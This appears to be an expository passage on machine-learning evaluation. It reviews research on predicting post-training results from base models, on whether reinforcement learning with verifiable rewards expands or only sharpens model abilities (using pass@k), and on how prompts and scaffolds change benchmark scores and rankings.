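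Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* that base models' scores on MMLU and similar exams correlate only weakly with their tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. They then built 28,683 pairs of answers to requests involving medicine, law, finance, complex instructions or creative writing. For each pair, one language model wrote an answer that met every requirement on a list, then rewrote it at about the same length so that it broke one to five of them. Another language model checked both versions. In a sample of 100 pairs, human reviewers agreed with 92 percent of the labels.

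A base model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher probability. These scores correlated at about 0.9 with the tuned versions' scores on the original tests. The models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so size probably accounts for some of that correlation. However, Qwen3 4B did better than Qwen2.5 7B on the pairs, and it also did better after Li and colleagues trained both with reinforcement learning. Parameter count would have predicted the opposite, though this is only one comparison.

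Coding agents are harder still to predict, because they must call tools in the right format over many steps and base models nearly always fail. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, avoid this by starting the base model near the end of a job that another agent has completed. They replay the successful agent's work and run the task's tests after every change to the code. The decisive step is the first change that makes the tests pass. The base model receives everything before that step as its input, and the researchers measure three things:

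- The bits per byte it assigns to the successful action, leaving out the tokens that only format the tool call.
- Whether it can pick that action from four options, where the other three are real attempts that failed the tests.
- Whether any of several continuations it writes passes the tests.

Yu and colleagues tested ten base models and compared the results with the tuned versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's tau. The three measures reached correlations of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 using agent runs from a different benchmark. HumanEval's correlation was −0.39, which is compatible with no relationship given only ten models, but either way HumanEval is not a useful guide. RepoBench, which asks a model to complete code using other files in the same project, did much better at 0.83.

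Scoring only the decisive step also worked better than averaging bits per byte over the agent's whole run, which gave a correlation of 0.92. Many earlier steps are incidental, so averaging over the whole run unfairly penalizes a model that would have done them differently.

The tuned versions came from different companies, whose different post-training could have helped or hurt any of them. Yu and colleagues therefore gave three of the base models identical supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 percent, in the order all three measures had predicted. Three models would fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so this adds only a little support. The agreement was also weaker for some measures when the agent runs came from other benchmarks.

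### When longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse

Base scores can also be a poor guide to when to stop pretraining, because they can keep rising while results after fine-tuning fall. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this "catastrophic overtraining" in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early 1-billion-parameter model from Ai2, on a set of conversations. The base model improved on every test until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the final checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse on the chat test AlpacaEval than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens, and 2 percent worse on the science questions in ARC. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

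The developer would have paid to train on 700 billion extra tokens and got a worse chat model, though "catastrophic" is a strong word for a loss of 2 or 3 percent. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, separately for each checkpoint to get the best score on the fine-tuning task, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain the result.

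Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which damages some of what the model learned before, and a change of the same size does more damage later in pretraining. To test this, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to the models' weights. As pretraining got longer, the noisy models' perplexity first fell and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern when the rate was high enough.

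They also worked out when the turn comes in a simplified two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. Learning feature n, with strength σₙ, removes σₙ² of error. It also gives noise in the weights another way to do harm, which adds 2dγ²σₙ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. In the simplest case, the noisy network's error therefore changes by:

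2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = σₙ(2dγ² − σₙ)

Further training helps as long as the next feature is stronger than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.3, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the error by 0.10, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.02. With more noise, further training starts to hurt sooner. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point, although a model that changes less may also learn less of the new task.

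The effect may be limited to small models with very long pretraining. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it. The number of tokens was also confounded with the learning rate, because the OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell.

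Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, reproduced the growing damage from fine-tuning and traced it largely to that fall in the learning rate. They measured several models' "sharpness", meaning how much their predictions change when the weights move slightly. The most informative case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Its sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall, and the damage from fine-tuning surged at the same point. If the number of tokens were the only cause, the damage should have grown steadily throughout.

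The number of tokens may still matter. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always ended at zero, yet the models with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. Rofin and colleagues measured how far scores fall from the base model to the fine-tuned one. A model that drops from 70 to 65 loses more than one that drops from 60 to 58, but it is still the better model. Rofin and colleagues' results therefore support the proposed mechanism more than the claim that extra pretraining makes the final model worse. They worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and acknowledge that their evidence for the role of the learning rate is correlational.

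They advise fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still teaches the task, since this preserved more of the base model's abilities for the same progress on the fine-tuning data. Developers can also reduce sharpness during pretraining by keeping the learning rate higher or shortening the period in which it falls.

### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

A similar problem arises within post-training, where many developers start reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models with SFT and then RLVR, using more than a million GPU-hours. They measured performance as the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

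In one setting with Llama 3 8B, the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) explained 43 percent of the variance in the score after reinforcement learning. Training on the same data for eight epochs gave a better SFT score than training for two, but a worse score after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly, but those models then gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on a random selection. For Qwen3 4B, SFT raised the score substantially, but the final result was no better than running reinforcement learning directly on the base model.

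Two other measurements predicted the outcome better. One is the loss on held-out examples from the SFT data, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples. The other is pass@k at a large k, in this case 64. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. For example, if model A always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 40 percent of the time, A scores higher on a single attempt, 50 percent to 40. But with 64 attempts B solves practically every problem and A still solves half, so B produces correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward on about twice as many problems.

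Kang and colleagues compared the predictors in two situations. In one, they varied the amount of SFT data and the number of epochs. In the other, they varied which examples went into the SFT data. The figures are Spearman correlations with the final ranking:

| Measurement after SFT | Llama 3 8B, amount varied | Mistral NeMo 12B, amount varied | Llama 3 8B, examples varied | Mistral NeMo 12B, examples varied |
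|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The last two columns have no figure for held-out loss because it depends on the SFT data. A model trained on short, simple solutions would have a low loss on held-out solutions of the same kind, but that loss cannot be compared with another model's loss on long ones.

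Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding any candidate that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. A developer who wants to predict the final score itself can run reinforcement learning on a few candidates and fit a line to the results. Sampling takes a lot of compute, since they drew 256 answers per problem to estimate pass@64 reliably. The experiments cover only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm, and the Llama and Mistral models were already instruction-tuned before the extra SFT. The experiments are good evidence about choosing between SFT checkpoints, but less direct evidence about choosing between base models.

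### What to measure at a checkpoint

*No Second Run* (2026) describes how one team handled these problems while pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team judged checkpoints partly by testing them after a small amount of SFT. It also tested each checkpoint under several protocols and kept the best score as an estimate of its ceiling. These measurements showed the model still improving when its base scores seemed to have stalled. The team also warns that a developer can raise base scores in ways that harm later training, for example by adding SFT data to pretraining too early.

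Even here, base scores were sometimes informative. In the final comparison with three other base models, the team's model ranked second both before and after all four had the same SFT.

The evidence supports different measurements for different plans:

| Planned adaptation | What to measure at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting only | The score with the prompt and number of examples planned for use |
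| Fine-tuning for one task | The score after a short run on some of the task's data at several learning rates, and any drop on general tests |
| Instruction tuning for chat | How often the model prefers good answers to flawed ones, and its results after a small, identical course of SFT |
| Training as a coding agent | The three measures at the decisive step, using tasks like those planned |
| SFT followed by reinforcement learning | Pass@k at a large k on similar problems, and held-out loss when comparing SFT runs on the same data |

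Perplexity on held-out text is still worth tracking, because it takes little compute to measure and can reveal faults during a training run. It can also help compare models of very different sizes, as long as they share a training objective and have not been instruction-tuned.

Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is harder than predicting its overall score. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that separate reinforcement learning runs on the same base model tend to improve results on the same problems, so an existing post-trained version predicts a new run's gains better than any measurement of the base model does. The existing version's gains on each problem correlated with the new run's gains at 0.37 for one base model and 0.28 for another, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best measurement of the base model. Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about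 14 percent of the variation between problems, and a developer post-training a new base model for the first time has no earlier version to use.

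## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out those the base model has?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often greatly raises a model's scores in mathematics and programming. But it can only reward correct answers that the model already sometimes produces, which is why pass@64 predicted its results so well. Researchers therefore disagree about what the training adds. Some think it mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already reach, an effect they call sharpening. Others think it can expand the set of problems the model can solve.

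The score on one attempt can't show whether reinforcement learning added an ability or brought out one the base model already had, because it would rise either way. Most of the debate is about how the base model and the trained model compare when each gets many attempts.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, because each problem then scores 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Evaluators instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate this for each problem:

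pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that a random group of k answers contains no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. The evaluator averages pass@k over all the problems.

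Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a base model solves each of them with a probability of 2 percent per attempt. After training, the model solves 60 of the problems 90 percent of the time and never solves the other 40. The base model's pass@k in this invented example is 1 − 0.98ᵏ:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 2 | 4% | 59% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
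| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is 27 times as good on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 46 attempts. Which has more ability depends on how many attempts count. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question reads one answer and could not pick the right one out of 256, but a programmer with a thorough set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes.

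A claim that a model can or can't solve a problem needs to state the number of attempts. Allowing unlimited attempts doesn't give a better definition, because a model that samples its tokens gives almost any text some tiny probability and would eventually write every solution. A model that fails 256 times may still be able to solve the problem. If the attempts are independent, 256 failures show with 95 percent confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2 percent.

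### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RLVR adds no new abilities. On six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to the much harder AIME 2024, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by RLVR alone. They also tested programming and problems about images, where the starting models had already had some post-training. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without solved examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

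The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but fell behind as k grew. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

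Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on problems from Omni-MATH, a competition set, and tested it as training went on. The Omni-MATH scores below are for problems held out of training:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
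| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Pass@256 fell later, eventually by about five points on Omni-MATH. After training with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 was within about two points of the base model's on Omni-MATH and slightly above it on MATH-500. These results are stronger evidence that ordinary RLVR fails to expand the set of problems a model can solve than that it always shrinks that set.

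The training algorithm helps explain this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO, a common algorithm that, like the training of Olmo 3, judges each answer against the average of its group. A group in which every answer fails therefore teaches the model nothing. If each answer has probability p of being correct, a group of G answers contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ, which is only 15 percent when p is 2 percent and G is 8. Training on easier problems also makes the model's answers more alike, so the model may stop producing its rare correct answers to hard problems.

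### When pass@k is a fair measure

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, since it usually depends only on the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. On a question with four options, it would need only 16 attempts to be right at least once 99 percent of the time.

Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working them out, which left 18 of 30. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5 percent of attempts. On AIME, the base model had solved seven such problems. It had at least one sound solution to five of them, and one other was too unclear to judge. The trained model had solved six and had sound solutions to four. On GSM8K, the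 base model had sound solutions to 24 of its 25 hardest problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

Their reading may have been generous. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME answers as examples of correct reasoning, but one contains two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where it should have 905. Its method is right, so the answer was not a pure guess, but the model was lucky to get it. The base model also overtook the trained one in programming, and that result is more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

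Pass@k is therefore a fair way to compare which problems two models can solve if wrong solutions rarely pass the check and both models get the same number of attempts and length limit. It is a poor measure on multiple-choice questions and other tests with few possible answers, unless someone also checks the reasoning. Sampling settings also matter, because a trained model's answers vary less at the same temperature. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's, and it still fell behind the base model at large k.

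### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math 7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every value of k, including the largest.

The difference makes sense because RLVR can only reinforce answers the model itself produces, while distillation trains it on solutions from elsewhere, which can teach it steps it would almost never have tried. Distilled models also kept their lead in the experiment where giving every model the same preparation nearly eliminated other tuning gains. Still, Yue and colleagues tested only one distilled model, and how well distillation works depends on the solutions in the training data.

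### Experiments in which the trained model solved more

The findings of Yue and colleagues may apply only to a common training method, not to reinforcement learning in general. If a model learns nothing from a problem because every attempt fails, the developer can change the training so that some attempts succeed.

Cai and colleagues did this in three rounds. In each round, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find those it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these, then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved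 226 of these at least once, but they no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before. Chance could move some problems in either direction but is unlikely to explain such an uneven result.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, and Cai and colleagues did not test the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning separately. Some of their starting scores are also surprisingly low. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got only 15.2 percent on MATH-500 on its first attempt. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that even smaller reasoning models got 85 to 91 percent of their MATH-500 answers right when they finished within the length limit. The 8-billion-parameter model may often have reached its length limit or given its answer in the wrong form, and training could fix either problem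 without making the model better at mathematics.

Another reply is that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that usually comes before reinforcement learning is responsible. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran reinforcement learning directly on intermediate checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, this raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they ran SFT first, SFT raised pass@32 and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning only refined them, whereas a model without SFT has to discover its own.

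If this is right, sharpening is a side effect of the usual order of training. However, 32 attempts are too few to show it. In the invented example, the trained model still leads at k = 32, although the base model can solve every problem and the trained model can solve only 60. Yue and colleagues ran their mathematics comparisons on models trained without an SFT stage, and the base models still solved more problems at larger k. Some of those base models were probably pretrained on some instruction data, which might have a similar effect to SFT, but nobody has shown that this explains the result.

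Bansal and colleagues also gave the base checkpoints eight solved examples, because those checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions, and gave the trained models none. Some training runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve the model, and the reported scores exclude them.

Their other results support the idea that reinforcement learning depends heavily on pretraining. The gains were weaker on MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning data to pretraining increased these gains much more than using a model four times as large. When SFT used about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one, it beat reinforcement learning on GSM8K at k = 8 and k = 32, much as distillation had. But SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

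Developers may also stop training too soon. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and graded its answers with a strict grader, which required the answer inside a special tag, and a lenient one, which accepted it anywhere. A short run mostly taught the model to use the tag, raising strict accuracy from 5.0 to 17.5 percent but lenient accuracy only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Progress then stalled, which Du and colleagues attributed to their schedule gradually lowering the learning rate. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

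That is an improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Du and colleagues tested this on a related mathematics model, using 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt also raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 76.0 percent it reached through training. On MATH-500, the examples helped less, raising the score from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, compared with 61.4 percent after training. Few-shot prompting is therefore not always a substitute for RLVR, even if training only brings out abilities the base model already has.

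### Twenty released models

Yang looked for new abilities in 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by comparing each with the model it was trained from. The starting models could already write long chains of reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. Yang took eight answers per problem and split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing, which is the gain from reaching an answer before the length limit.
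- Reliability, which is the gain from being right more often once the model finishes.
- Reach, which is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When the length limit was tight, most of the change was in whether models finished their answers. Most of it was in reliability when the starting model already had enough room to finish. Sixteen of the 20 models were trained with enough room, and all of them became more reliable on physics.

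Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row 43 percent of the time, so many apparent discoveries should be false. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by sampling more answers or reading the solutions, and only 3.5 percent turned out to be real discoveries. The 20 models include ProRL v2, from a project that had reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. At the length limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within that limit.

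### Agents that use tools

Expansion seems more plausible for agents, since they can use what they find at one step to choose the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the film before it knows whose nationality to look up, so repeating a single search many times would not help.

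In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on 200 questions. The trained and original versions each had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of searching. On 100 questions that needed chained searches, the trained version solved 81 and the original 77. The trained version solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Its lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what happened in mathematics. It improved mainly at using the information it retrieved rather than at choosing what to search for. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions lowered the original's total from 77 to 73.

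These numbers are small: if each of the six questions that changed were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22 percent of the time. The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the SFT agent never did, while the SFT agent solved one that the other never did. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time. SFT used a single expert demonstration per question, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from more varied demonstrations.

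*KARL* (2026) describes agents trained from the open model GLM 4.5 Air to answer research questions. The trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16, and the paper takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen. But sharpening alone could produce the same pattern. In the invented example, the trained model scores 59 percent with two attempts and the base model 28 percent with 16, although the base model can solve more problems. Comparing the two models with hundreds of attempts each would be a better test.

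### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Researchers can also test what training adds by giving the base model small parts of the trained model's answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using the base model of Qwen3 4B and a version they trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

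They had the two models write each answer together. At every position, both models calculate which token they consider most likely to come next. If they agree, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they disagree, the program inserts the trained model's first choice. The base model then continues from the new text. Zhang and colleagues compared this with simpler changes to the base model's answers:

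| Change to the base model's answers | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The base and trained models differed at about 4 percent of token positions, and using the trained model's token at those positions recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. The opening word "Alright", which the trained model habitually uses, recovered 35 percent alone. Adding "Wait", a word the trained model often uses before checking its work, made the base model much worse when a simple rule decided where to put it. The trained model apparently checks its work when doing so is useful, and copying its vocabulary doesn't transfer that ability.

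This fits the view that the base model already has most of the skills it needs, but 4 percent is still a substantial number of tokens. The jointly written answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model wrote around 250 tokens of each. Each of those tokens also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The experiment shows that the base model can write most of a good solution if another model makes certain choices for it, but not that it would have made those choices itself.

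RLVR also seems to do more than raise the probability of answers the base model already favours. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which favours whole answers that the base model already considers probable. It recovered 18 to 27 percent of RLVR's gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model evidently makes some useful choices that the base model does not rank highly.

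With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4 percent. The trained model's lead had disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The two models writing together solved 67.5 percent, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. The trained model's choices may therefore help with more problems than it can solve alone, perhaps because its own answers are too alike. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created solutions the base model could never reach.

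Measurements inside the models also suggest a fairly limited change. Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened features close to the model's output, such as those for line breaks, arithmetic operators and answer markers. Strengthening these features directly in the base model gave about the same strict accuracy as the short training run. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR changes the probabilities of the model's outputs rather than how the model represents arithmetic errors. But Du and colleagues also found features that the trained model needs for arithmetic, and strengthening those in the base model recovered little of the gain, so some of what training does is harder to reproduce.

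### Larger models and longer training

Most of these experiments use open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and none tests a closed model from a leading laboratory. Such a test would require hundreds of answers per problem from the model both before and after reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't get the earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues, whose largest model has 4 billion parameters, leave to future work the question of whether their findings hold for frontier models.

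Results from smaller models are only weak evidence of what happens with scale. In *LUMOS* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters scores 74 percent on GSM8K with RLVR and 18 percent with SFT, but the gap is much smaller at 32 billion. The paper suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models and only makes larger ones more efficient at finding answers. But it also finds that SFT works better on larger models, which could explain the narrower gap, so this is not strong evidence that RLVR adds less to them.

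The choice of problems and the length of training may matter more than size. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that hard problems contribute little to the overall gain but do the most to expand what a model can solve, and that the model needs extended training to adapt to them. The formula for GRPO groups suggests why this might take so long. When a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem, only 0.8 percent of groups of eight contain a success. At 2 percent, 15 percent do. If practice on easier problems raises the chance on harder ones even slightly, the harder problems begin to provide useful training, and the model can then move on to others. Over a long enough run, this could produce a model that reliably solves problems the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts, even though each step only reinforced answers the model had already found.

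## How much of a score is due to the prompt and the surrounding software?

In experiments by Du and colleagues, adding a few solved examples to the prompt nearly doubled a base model's GSM8K score without changing its weights. Anyone comparing models therefore has to decide whether to give them all the same prompt or find a good one for each. Anyone comparing agents has to make the same decision about the scaffold, the software around the model.

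The prompt often determines which of several similar models ranks first. Changing the scaffold usually moves a coding agent's score by only a few points, but some combinations of model and scaffold do much better or worse than others. Changing the scaffold can also multiply the cost.

### Sensitivity to wording

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence that small changes in wording can have large effects. In one 2024 study it describes, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

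More capable models are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 percent. The leading models' scores are often so close that even a loss this small can change their ranking.

### One prompt for all models or one for each

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, compare two rules for choosing a model. The team comes from the business software company SAP and from Stanford. If the adaptation in S(M, A, T) is a prompt P, the rules are:

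- Fixed prompt: choose the model with the highest S(M, P₀, T).
- Optimized prompt: choose the model with the highest S(M, P_M, T).

An evaluation can give every model the same prompt, P₀, or give each model M its own prompt, P_M, which an automatic optimizer produces starting from P₀. Most public benchmarks use the same prompt for every model. Firms commonly adjust the prompt to the model before they deploy it, so testing with P_M is closer to what they do.

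The optimizer improves the instruction in a loop:

1. The model answers five training questions with the current instruction.
2. Another model, GPT-4o, criticises the results, and the optimizer uses the criticism to propose a new instruction.
3. The model answers up to 100 validation questions with the new instruction.
4. If the new instruction scores higher than the old one, the optimizer keeps it. Otherwise it goes back to the old one.

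The optimizer goes through these steps 24 times for each model and dataset, and the evaluator then scores the final instruction on test questions.

Optimizing the instruction can prevent a correct answer from being marked wrong. One GSM8K question asks how many trees Tom has left after ten years. Model D correctly worked out 91, but it ended by writing that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years. The grading program took the last number in the text, 10, and marked the answer wrong. With the optimized instruction to highlight its final answer at the end, Model D got 91 again and the program accepted it.

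Sadjoli and colleagues tested five models from 2024, three of them closed and two open-weight, with 8 and 123 billion parameters. They used three public benchmarks and five internal business datasets. The business tasks were routing requests to a digital assistant, answering questions about product documentation, advising customers, turning requests into database queries, and extracting data from delivery notes. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after optimization was 0.23. Ignoring ties, this means that the two rankings agreed on about 62 percent of pairs. Five of the eight datasets show how much the results varied:

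| Dataset | Tau | Best model before | Best model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.11 | B (85.0) | D (93.0) |
| OpenBookQA | −0.11 | C (97.4) | B (97.2) |
| Questions about documentation | 0.53 | A and D (77.0) | A (82.4) |
| Customer advice | −0.40 | C (68.2) | E (71.3) |
| Request routing | 0.95 | B and C (88.6) | B (89.2) |

The average of 0.23 probably overstates the effect of the prompt. With only five models, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.2. On GSM8K, all five models originally scored between 80.7 and 85.0 on 300 questions, and chance would typically move each score by about 2 points. Their order could easily have changed on a new set of questions with the same prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat any optimization runs, so they can't separate the effect of the prompts from chance.

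The larger changes in individual scores are more convincing. On delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6 to 73.1, because it had often returned empty fields with the original prompt. A firm that used only that prompt would have rejected Model B for a fault that a better instruction could largely correct.

Optimization can also lower a score. On customer advice, Model C fell from 68.2 to 64.9 and from first place to last, even though the optimizer keeps only changes that help on the validation questions. An instruction can do better on those questions by luck, or because it suits them but not the test questions. For database queries, the test questions included those used for optimization, so gains on that dataset may not carry over to new requests.

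The models' names are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. It also included no reasoning models, which may depend less on instructions about how to work through a problem.

### Asking the model to reason first

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, did include a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 Mini. They tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, first with HELM's usual prompt, which has no solved examples and does not ask for reasoning. They then tried four alternatives. One had almost the same content in a new layout, one asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and two came from automatic optimizers that also chose solved examples. The table gives average scores over the seven benchmarks:

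| Model | HELM prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Best of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model was given its best prompt, but the six models stayed in the same order on the average. Someone choosing a model for one task therefore has more reason to worry about the prompt than someone choosing a model for general use.

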